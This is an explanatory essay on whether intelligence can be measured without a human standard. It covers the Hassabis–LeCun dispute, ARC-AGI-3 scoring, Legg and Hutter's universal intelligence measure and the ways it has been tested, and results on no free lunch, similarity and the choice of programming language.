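### Hassabis's argument from generality

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, saying "We suck at it" because good play requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves and people lack the memory to do this.

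Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right", as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports.

Hassabis's distinction relies on an idea from the theory of computing. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any other Turing machine can. Hassabis argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and the large models behind today's AI approximately fit this description. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree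 in what it is learning, but thought that this limits how well a general system performs without stopping it from being general.

Hassabis also drew the opposite lesson from the chess example. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, because he has finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis was impressed that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

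LeCun did not accept this. According to Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*, he holds that humans are extremely specialised and that "general" is the wrong word for human-level intelligence. He pointed again to chess and to the limits on how efficiently people can do such things. Hassabis treats the limits on time and memory as a qualification, but LeCun treats them as the main point.

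### What unlimited time and memory leave out

LeCun has the stronger argument about measurement. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions per second, and a person works through the same program by hand at one minute per position. The person would eventually choose the same moves, but would need almost two years without sleep to do what the program does in one second, which is far too slow to play a real game.

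If a measure gave credit for everything a system could do with unlimited time and memory, every universal machine would get full marks on every computable task. Magnus Carlsen would tie with a beginner who had a chess program's instructions, and both would tie with a 1980s home computer that had an endless supply of disks. Such a measure couldn't rank them. Real tests therefore set limits, such as five minutes for a route puzzle, because differences in ability appear only under limits.

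The word "learn" causes a further difficulty. A universal machine can run a program once it has it, but may not be able to discover that program from a reasonable number of examples, which is closer to what we mean by learning. Commenting on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran noted that a universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original does. Easwaran suggested that this could make the universal machine much less intelligent, especially if the intelligence is really in the program. Easwaran thinks much talk of general intelligence confuses whatever kind of intelligence humans have with Turing's concept of universal computation.

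Hassabis's examples also raise the issue of who or what we are measuring. No single person could build a 747. It took thousands of people, with written records, machine tools and the results of earlier generations. Chollet writes in a footnote that people who pool their efforts or use external resources do become more general, but that the gain is incremental and still fundamentally different from universality.

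Whether the footnote is right depends on what "universality" means. It seems wrong in Turing's sense, because the machine's universality depends on its endless tape. A brain has a finite memory, so by itself it isn't a universal machine even in principle, whereas a person with an unlimited supply of paper can carry out any program. If universality means performing well at everything within realistic limits, Chollet is surely right that no group of people comes close. Tools can still help a good deal within those limits. MacGregor and colleagues mention 1971 experiments in which people and a computer worked on route puzzles together and found routes at least as short as those the computer found alone, and often shorter.

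So "what humans can do" depends on whether we mean one person, a person with a computer, or a whole civilisation. ARC Prize faced this problem when it let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code while playing the games in ARC-AGI-3. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight guards and predict where patrols would move. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, under different conditions from the human tests.

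### Why the two defences do not add up

Someone defending a human standard can't easily use both arguments, because they depend on opposite premises. Chollet's argument assumes that people are specialised. If human minds were good at everything, there would be no need to choose a scope and no special reason to prefer human tasks. Hassabis's argument assumes that people are general, since otherwise comparing a machine with people would only compare it with one specialised system among many.

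Part of the conflict arises because the two sides compare people with different things. Both are impressed by how far humans have gone beyond the lives they evolved for, and Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise. A person is very general compared with a thermostat but very specialised compared with a machine that could do every computable task quickly. Easwaran takes a sensible middle position in the Daily Nous discussion. Humans are more general than thermostats, calculators, most bacteria and probably many animals. But some animals, and artificial systems such as corporations, governments, Wikipedia and now some neural networks, may have abilities so different from ours that neither they nor we are "more general". How a person ranks against one of these therefore depends on how much weight each task is given.

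A more direct problem with using Hassabis's argument to defend human task lists is that these lists contain only tasks that people actually do, usually within hours or days, not everything a brain could learn with unlimited time. Even if brains are universal in Turing's sense, tasks missing from a list still have zero weight, so the objection that human lists leave things out still applies.

Hassabis's argument is more useful against the claim that calling humans general is circular. If generality means the ability to learn anything computable in principle, then the standard comes from the theory of computing rather than from people's own definition of themselves as general. But the word then applies to a great many machines and is little help in judging how capable any of them is.

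### Accusing the sceptics of anthropocentrism

The charge of anthropocentrism can also come from people who use a human standard themselves. In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They start from a common informal definition, by which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They also assume that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nothing has it as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", though LeCun, one of the best-known people in AI, had publicly defended that view two months earlier.

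Chen and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They think many sceptics show anthropocentric bias by demanding more of machines than of people. For example, we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We would also credit an alien with intelligence if we knew it only by radio, so they think it unfair to insist that an AI must have a body.

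Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this puzzling, because the four had defined general intelligence by human tasks, and some cognitive tasks that humans perform involve controlling a body. By that definition, an alien without a body might be intelligent but would lack human-style general intelligence, and it is not clear why pointing this out would be biased.

"Anthropocentric" can describe a standard whose tasks come from people, or a judge who applies a standard more strictly to machines than to people. Chen and colleagues accept the first and object to the second, which is coherent. Their example of Stephen Hawking supports this position, since nobody thought his paralysis made him less intelligent. But the position helps them only if control of a body is not on the list of cognitive tasks. Whether it belongs there is a decision about scope, which can't be settled by calling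 the other side biased.

Another commenter, the philosopher Tim Maudlin, objects to judging intelligence by output alone. In principle, a gigantic look-up table could contain a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any written test, but no one would call it intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we also know that a human brain produced it, and Maudlin regards this as legitimate evidence. In his analogy, a quick look at fruit in a shop is normally enough to tell whether it grew on a tree, but not once we learn that people have been making convincing imitations. His standard is not simply that the thinker must be human, since he would more readily infer intelligence from the behaviour of a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

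Chollet shares some of Maudlin's caution. When a computer masters chess, people often complain that critics have moved the goalposts by no longer counting chess as a sign of intelligence. Chollet thinks this complaint rests on overly anthropocentric assumptions. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A program may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else. Chen and colleagues apply the word "anthropocentric" to the opposite practice, treating the same behaviour differently in people and machines.

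On this narrower point Chollet's reasoning is stronger, because an inference that works for people can fail for systems built differently. Unlike Maudlin, he still wants to judge by performance. He proposes testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, where a table of stored answers would be of little use.

### Human performance in the scoring of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI benchmarks apply Chollet's argument, and the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 shows that setting a "human reference point" involves many decisions. ARC Prize counts a system's actions because each one gives the system experience with the game. A system that needs fewer actions has learned more efficiently from experience, which is roughly what Chollet means by intelligence.

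ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions with the human baseline. Its worked examples fit the formula

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 1, one that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. Later levels count for more because each level is weighted by its number in the sequence. In a game with five levels, the last one carries 5/15 of the total weight, so a system that fails only that level can score at most 66.7%.

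The cap limits the credit for beating people. By this formula, a system reaches 1.15 by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A system that uses half as many actions would score 4 without the cap, but it still gets 1.15. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, so most of its lead over the human players could not raise its score. The total cannot go above 100% either, so an excellent level can only make up for a weaker one in the same game.

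ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize originally used a stricter human baseline, the second-best player on each level, with a cap of 100%. This made luck too important, since one fortunate early choice by a top player could set a standard that others had no fair chance of reaching. A player could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player and raised the cap, which added only about half a percentage point to scores for both people and AI systems.

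Even the median player is better than the typical participant, because only those who finished a level count towards its baseline. When ARC Prize says that people can solve all 135 games, it means that at least two participants out of around ten finished each one. In its data for the 25 public games, participants completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only two of 14 succeeded. The baseline on the hardest levels therefore reflects the stronger players, and a system that scores 100% has done considerably better than an average person would.

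ARC Prize publishes its scoring rules, and its decisions are reasonable for a test of whether a machine can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do. But each decision affects what "human-level" means, and Chollet's argument for a human scope doesn't determine any of them, including whether to compare machines with the second-best player or the median one, and whether to reward a system for doing better than that player.

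### Whether the human scope is still the only one

Chollet's case has always depended on a premise about what machines can currently do. When he wrote it in 2019, his scope was well beyond them, and it remained so for years. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September 2026, Astra had a nearly perfect score in its more favourable set-up. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

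This is not a failure given Chollet's stated goal of guiding research towards a human-like form of intelligence. He said that other definitions could be valid for other purposes. A test meant to show when machines have caught up with people on a certain kind of task has succeeded once it shows that, though it is then of little use for comparing the machines with one another.

Whether researchers can assess anything else depends on what "human-relevant" means. If it means tasks that people can perform, the premise no longer holds, since researchers already score systems on open conjectures and protein structures. Chollet wrote that it would be pointless to include tasks people couldn't do in an intelligence test. Such tasks are pointless in a test taken only by people, who would all score zero, but not in one that machines also take.

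If "human-relevant" means tasks whose results people want, the premise is much easier to defend. Somebody has to write the tasks, pay for the tests and care about the outcome, and it is hard to see why anyone would do so for tasks that don't interest them. This reading makes a human frame almost unavoidable in practice, but it leaves much of Chollet's position unsupported, because the tasks, the unit of difficulty and the pass mark would no longer have to come from human performance.

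His comparison with fitness leads to the same conclusion. A sprinter's time over 100 metres is evidence of general fitness only because human abilities tend to go together. A car covers the distance faster but cannot do sit-ups, and no one would give it a fitness score. We can still compare the speeds of the sprinter, a horse and the car, because metres and seconds do not depend on how fast humans can run. People chose to measure speed because they care about it, but that choice did not require them to cap the scale slightly above the average runner's speed.

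## Weighting tasks by simplicity instead of human relevance

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for intelligence that depends on people as little as metres and seconds do. They distilled the definitions of many psychologists and AI researchers into an informal one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

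### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

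Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't assume that every agent understands language. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. The agent has to learn from the rewards both what the task is and how to do it.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether the coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a different guess may be better, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and switch.

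The score of an agent π in an environment μ is V(π, μ), the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Without such a limit, two agents that collected reward forever could both have infinite totals. The usual solution is to make later rewards count for less, but then someone has to choose how quickly their value falls, and different choices would produce different rankings of agents.

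### Which environments count, and for how much

The measure covers every computable environment, meaning any that a computer program could simulate. An environment can involve chance, as in the coin game, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter point out that no law of standard physics is uncomputable in this sense, so the measure seems to cover anything an agent could meet in the real world. It also covers infinitely many environments that no one would ever care about.

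These environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights, however small, would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler environments more weight.

The argument for weighting tasks by simplicity is based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an IQ test question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We still think 10 is the intelligent answer, because "add two each time" is a much simpler rule.

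An agent that follows Occam's razor will sometimes be unlucky. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" You get the note only if you say yes. By the 13th note any sensible person would say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards the sensible policy on average. Giving more weight to simple environments has this effect, because a game with an arbitrary exception in round 13 takes longer to describe than the same game without it.

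### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

Legg and Hutter define simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A short program can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity despite its length. A long string of random digits has high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than writing it out.

The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends to some extent on the programming language, or reference machine. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has the weight 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent is then

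Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. This is again a weighted sum, but the weights now depend only on how long each environment takes to describe.

The weights fall very quickly. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and two agents, R and S, earned the following rewards.

| Complexity | Weight | Reward of R | Reward of S |
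|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.128 | 0.117 |

R has the higher total even though S does perfectly in the most complex environment and R fails there completely. S gains only about 0.001 from its perfect result, while R gains 0.0125 from its small lead in the simplest environment. A lead of less than 0.01 there would have cancelled out S's success.

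### Why Legg and Hutter think the measure is unbiased

Legg and Hutter argue that the problems and weights in ordinary intelligence tests depend on the designers' culture, values and theory of intelligence. They base their own measure, universal intelligence, on computation. All general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, which suggests to them that computation is a fundamental concept and not the product of a particular culture. They therefore call universal intelligence "in no way anthropocentric", although they admit that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine.

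In theory, the measure fully resolves the complaint that human task lists leave things out, because every computable environment has a weight above zero. In the earlier example, systems X and Z tied on a human-referenced measure because they differed only on tasks that people neither do nor value. Universal intelligence would rank Z higher, provided those tasks can be written as computable environments. More generally, it ranks one agent above another if the first does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

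Specialized systems score low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn a lot of reward in chess but can do nothing else, and chess has very little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has earned after each observation, and usually picks the best action. This program plays chess very badly but learns simple patterns in a huge number of environments, so it has higher universal intelligence.

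Legg and Hutter are much less sure how people would score. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, so they wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning programs. They think it would take experiments to find out.

### Tests that rank learning programs

Hernández-Orallo developed an early test based on similar ideas, the C-test, in the late 1990s. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, but a formal measure of complexity determines how hard each one is. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, report that people's C-test scores correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test.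 However, they no longer considered the C-test universal after Sanghi and Dowe's small program scored reasonably well on IQ tests. The C-test also tests only prediction, whereas an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework has to act, explore and plan.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test in which agents have to act. They generated environments by choosing symbols at random to write programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added one for random numbers. Any particular short program is more likely to come up this way than any particular long one, so simple environments automatically get more weight without their complexity having to be calculated. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran every program twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent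 acting at random would average zero.

Most of the agents they tested faced 10,000 of these programs. The simplest agent acted at random. The next kept track of which action had earned the highest average reward and mostly repeated it. Three others were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, which needed so much computing power that Legg and Veness gave it fewer programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents finished in exactly the order that Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter runs MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Small changes to the language made no real difference.

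This was a fairly easy test to pass. One would expect MC-AIXI to do well because it is a practical approximation of AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition has the highest possible universal intelligence. One version of Q-learning includes another as a special case, so the broader version could hardly do worse, since Legg and Veness searched for the best settings of each. The results show that the formula can be turned into a test that ranks similar programs sensibly, but not whether it can compare very different kinds of agent, which was the reason for wanting a universal measure.

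### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues compared very different agents by giving the same games to 20 people and to Q-learning, an algorithm they did not consider very intelligent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later took this trial as a sign that the prototype was flawed.

The player moves between cells on a screen. Two characters, Good and Evil, also move between cells, leaving positive rewards and penalties in the ones they visit. Both repeat the same sequence of moves. The player isn't told any of this, and has to work out which character is Good and then predict where it will go next. A player who moves at random scores 0 on average, and the maximum is 1.

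The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department. Each played seven games, which had three to nine cells and lasted 20 to 80 moves, or 350 in total. To avoid giving people an advantage, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used neutral symbols for the characters, so that Evil, for example, did not look like a skull.

People scored 0.237 on average and Q-learning scored 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, this does not prove that the two were equally good, but the results are consistent with a human lead of at most about 0.05. Both did worse when the characters' movements followed a more complex pattern, especially Q-learning, so the formal measure of complexity gave some indication of how hard a game was.

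Before the experiment, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings in 1,000 practice sessions each and keeping the best one. The people had no practice at these games, but they had a lifetime of other experience and could carry over what they learned from one game to the next.

Insa Cabrera's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), reports that most participants said they had not understood how the games worked until about halfway through, and had mostly acted at random until then. They also found the patterns hard to memorise, and some found the coloured cells distracting. In a separate trial with eight cells, a program that knew which character was Good and simply stepped towards it whenever possible scored nearly 0.5, about twice as much as either the people or Q-learning.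 This suggests that the games were so short that they mainly measured how quickly a player could work out how they worked.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also thought the test was at fault, and they suspected its weighting. In their view, a weighting that favours simple environments leaves almost no room for rich interaction. They wanted future tests to give more weight to knowledge that builds up over time.

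Their experiment is weak evidence for this diagnosis, because it did not really use Legg and Hutter's weighting. The researchers fixed the number of cells in advance, with one game for each size, and generated the characters' moves at random. Legg and Veness consider this a significant departure from universal intelligence. They suspect that people did no better than Q-learning because the games consisted of simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than humans.

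One could also accept the result and conclude that people are not especially intelligent in the universal sense, as Legg and Hutter had thought possible. I don't think we can tell from the experiment which explanation is right. A better experiment would take environments from a general programming language, as Legg and Veness did, and give people enough time to understand each one. This would be difficult because Legg and Veness could not understand many of their environments once the programs reached about 30 symbols, and volunteers would not play 100,000 rounds.

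### The score can only be estimated

No one can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

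Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep their strong definition of intelligence and look for better ways to approximate it.

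I find this convincing up to a point. Legg and Veness showed that sampling random programs gives a usable estimate, and Kolmogorov complexity has computable substitutes, such as Levin's, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. But an estimate reflects only the sampled environments, so the steep fall in the weights as complexity increases is a serious problem.

### Why rare abilities barely register

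Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments, those with a complexity of at most four bits, would carry about 95% of the total weight. The rest, where "more interesting things might happen", would share the remaining 5%, so a genius who was not very good at simple things would get a low score.

Many of the simplest environments are useless for comparing agents, for example because they always give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose using only environments in which the agent's actions can always affect its reward. This condition would exclude draughts in its usual form, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. They suggest changing the scoring so that losing later is better than losing sooner.

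The 95% figure is only a rough calculation, and simple environments need not dominate to this extent. In Legg and Veness's test, programs of up to ten symbols made up just under 40% of the environments. Long programs far outnumber short ones, which partly offsets the lower weight of each. Legg and Veness also discarded programs that lacked instructions for reading input or writing output, which must have removed many of the shortest.

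Even so, any particular complex environment has almost no weight. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe, chess has a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). An agent that became perfect at chess would raise its score less than one that improved its result in a 10-bit guessing game by one part in a billion. Even a random sample of a trillion programs would practically never include chess.

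The same applies to any ability that is useful only in environments that take a long time to describe. Many human abilities, such as practising law or comforting a friend, are probably of this kind. Insa Cabrera says the chance of randomly generating an environment that requires higher cognitive abilities is practically zero, and notes that social behaviour took many millions of years to evolve on Earth.

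An equally specialised alien ability would have the same problem. Z outranks X in theory, but if Z's additional abilities show up only in complex environments, the two would tie again in any test we could run. Critics of human task lists wanted a measure that would reveal abilities we had not thought of. Universal intelligence could reveal such an ability if the ability helped in a great many simple environments, as a faster way of finding patterns in arbitrary data would. But the measure would almost certainly miss a machine that was extraordinarily good at one complicated thing.

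Giving complex environments more weight isn't enough, because a complex environment may still be easy. Legg and Hutter mention a very intricate one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe another in which the difficult part appears only after one specific sequence of actions. If that sequence consists of 20 choices between two actions, only about one sequence in a million leads there, so almost every agent will find the environment simple. They also discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to count only environments above a minimum complexity. But it is unclear where to set the minimum, and the test would no longer be much use for comparing less intelligent agents.

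Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, avoids weights. He treats the comparison of two agents as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. A single environment can't sensibly decide the comparison, because for any agent there is another that ignores its observations and simply performs the actions the first would have taken in that environment. If no randomness is involved, both earn the same reward.

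With infinitely many environments, however, some voting rules prevent any finite group from deciding the result, so the 16 simplest environments could no longer do so. Mathematicians can prove that such rules exist but cannot give a concrete example, so no one could use one to compare real systems. An agent would also get no credit for a rare ability, because two agents that differed in only finitely many environments would always tie, however much better one of them did in those environments.

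## Whether any weighting can be free of an observer

Legg and Hutter weighted tasks by program length so that no one's interests would decide how much a task counts. They knew this was the difficult step. In discussing IQ tests, they write that cultures value different mental abilities, so a truly objective comparison may be impossible, and that their own definition would face the same problem.

A weighting would be free of an observer if it depended on no one's interests, abilities or choice of language for describing the tasks. Critics argue that no such weighting exists, because someone always has to choose the weights. Three mathematical results seem to support them: one about equal weights, one about similarity, and one about the programming language used to measure description length.

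### Equal weights make every system tie

The most obvious way to avoid favouring anyone is to count every possible task equally. Suppose a program has studied some mushrooms and must now say whether two new ones are edible. There are four possibilities for the new mushrooms, and the table gives the share of correct answers for two programs.

| First and second mushroom | Program that answers "yes, yes" | Program that answers "yes, no" |
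|---|---|---|
| edible, edible | 100% | 50% |
| edible, poisonous | 50% | 100% |
| poisonous, edible | 50% | 0% |
| poisonous, poisonous | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Every other way of answering also averages 50%, including tossing a coin. Studying the earlier mushrooms doesn't help, because all four possibilities are logically consistent with whatever the program saw.

This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Chollet discusses in his argument for a human scope. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, which covers programs that search for the best of many options. Wolpert (2020) sums up the general result in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stating that if all problems are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well.

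*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. We learn that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, including 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them is a cubic formula that turns 0 into 9.

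Past success doesn't justify our guess either, because working out which kinds of rule tend to succeed is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a huge population is born with one fixed rule, and every possible rule is equally common. Each day the creatures face one number, and those whose rule gives the wrong answer die. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so every creature alive after three days has a rule that gives the right answers for those. On the fourth day the number is new, and only one in 19 survives, which is no better than chance. For selection to produce creatures that can handle new cases, some rules must be more common than others at the start.

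A measure that counts every task equally gives every system the same score, so anyone who wants to rank systems has to count some tasks more than others.

Equal weighting isn't neutral either, because there is more than one way to treat possibilities equally. With the two mushrooms, we could give equal weight to each of the four rows of the table. We could also give equal weight to the number of edible mushrooms, which is zero, one or two. "One edible" then has a weight of a third, shared between two rows. Suppose a program learns whether the first mushroom is edible and guesses that the second is the same. It is right half the time if we weight the rows equally, but two thirds of the time if we weight the numbers equally, so learning from experience helps only under the second weighting.

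Wolpert's view of equal weights has been unclear. In 2020 he described them as a tool for proving theorems and denied that he was recommending them. But according to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), he had earlier argued that they have a preferred status because they represent the average case. The 2022 paper replies that anyone who assumes a distribution over learning problems, equal or not, must give a reason for it. This seems right, and it applies to Legg and Hutter's weights as well.

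Igel and Toussaint also explain, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, that when the search problems in a set are equally likely, the tie occurs only if the set is closed under shuffling. If a problem is in such a set, so is every problem made by redistributing the same values among the options. Very few sets meet this condition, and those that arise in practice are unlikely to. On a map of hills, for example, neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern.

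The theorems therefore rule out a measure that treats all conceivable tasks alike, but they don't determine which tasks should count more. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) interprets unequal weights as degrees to which we care about different problems. This is a natural reading for an engineer, but the mathematics equally allows the weights to represent how often each problem occurs, whether or not anyone cares about it.

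### Why similarity needs weights too

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success in a "wide range" of environments. To judge whether a range is wide, we have to decide which tasks are different and which are variations on one another. Satosi Watanabe's 1969 ugly duckling theorem shows that logic alone can't settle this.

Suppose we have two ducklings, A and B, and a young swan, C. We might say that A and B are more like each other than either is to C because they have more properties in common. If we identify a property with the group of birds that have it, there are eight possible properties. One belongs to no bird, three belong to just one bird each, three belong to a pair, and one belongs to all three birds.

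A and B share exactly two of these properties, the one that belongs only to A and B and the one that belongs to all three objects. A and C also share exactly two, and so do B and C. By this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as it is to another duckling. In general, every pair among n objects shares 2^(n−2) properties (Imafuku, 2025, *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*). With ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 properties.

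The result seems absurd because we don't normally treat all properties as equally important. Suppose "is yellow" is true only of A and B, and "is either the first duckling or the swan" is true only of A and C. If we give "is yellow" a weight of 3 and every other property a weight of 1, A and B have a similarity of 4, while A and C have a similarity of 2. The ducklings are now more alike only because we chose to give colour more weight.

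Whether two tasks are similar also depends on which of their properties we count. Most people would say that chess is similar to draughts but not to translating a poem, because of the properties they count. The theorem therefore affects claims that a system can handle tasks very different from those it practised on.

To break the tie, Imafuku weights each property according to the length of the shortest program that can pick out the objects that have it. Each extra bit multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1, length makes no difference and the ugly duckling problem returns. If it is close to 0, only the shortest program matters. Legg and Hutter use a factor of one half.

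The number of programs roughly doubles with each additional bit, so if each bit multiplied a program's weight by more than one half, the weights would add up to infinity. This supports the universalists, because it shows that halving is not just a matter of taste, although smaller factors would also work. But it doesn't settle how to measure the length of a program.

### How the programming language changes the weights

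A program's length depends on the reference machine. For example, calculating an average may take one short command in a statistics language but several lines in another language.

The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Suppose U and V are two universal machines, meaning that each can run any program once it has a suitable interpreter. To run a program for V on U, we can put an interpreter for V in front of it. The shortest program for U is therefore never longer than this combination:

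K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of the interpreter

The same holds in the other direction, so an object's complexity on the two machines differs by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. If a file has a complexity of a billion bits, a constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in this field usually regard the choice of machine as mostly unimportant, because they only prove theorems that are true for every universal machine.

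But Legg and Hutter's measure uses weights of 2^(−K), where K is the complexity, so adding a constant to K divides the weight by a constant factor. A difference of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, changes a weight by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

Changing description lengths by just two bits can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with three environments of 3, 5 and 10 bits, agent R led agent S by 0.128 to 0.117. Suppose another language needs 5 bits instead of 3 for the simplest environment, and 8 instead of 10 for the most complex one. S then leads by 0.0445 to 0.0438, although neither agent has changed.

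Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a more extreme case. If a coin is tossed a million times, the shortest program that prints the results on an ordinary machine will almost certainly be about a million bits long. A second machine could print that same string whenever its input is 0. When the input starts with 1, it would run the rest exactly as the ordinary machine does. On this machine the string has a complexity of one bit, and every other program is only one bit longer than before. The second machine is just as universal as the first, even though it looks rigged.

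### A weighting under which the best agent fails

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used rigged machines of this kind to argue against the claim that universal intelligence, Hutter's own measure, is objective. Their main example is AIXI, which is guaranteed the top score only if it and the measure use the same machine.

They prove that AIXI can get almost the lowest conceivable score on another machine. AIXI must take some first action, so suppose it presses the left button. In an environment called Trap, an agent that first presses left receives a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action brings a reward of 1 forever. A computer can easily simulate Trap, so the measure covers it.

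Now give Trap a weight of 0.99 and multiply all the original weights by 0.01. Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the total in any environment is between 0 and 1. AIXI's new score is therefore

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (its old score) ≤ 0.01

An agent that always presses the right button scores at least 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can bring the two scores as close to 0 and 1 as we like. The new weighting is still universal in the technical sense, because every computable environment has a weight above zero and some universal machine produces these weights.

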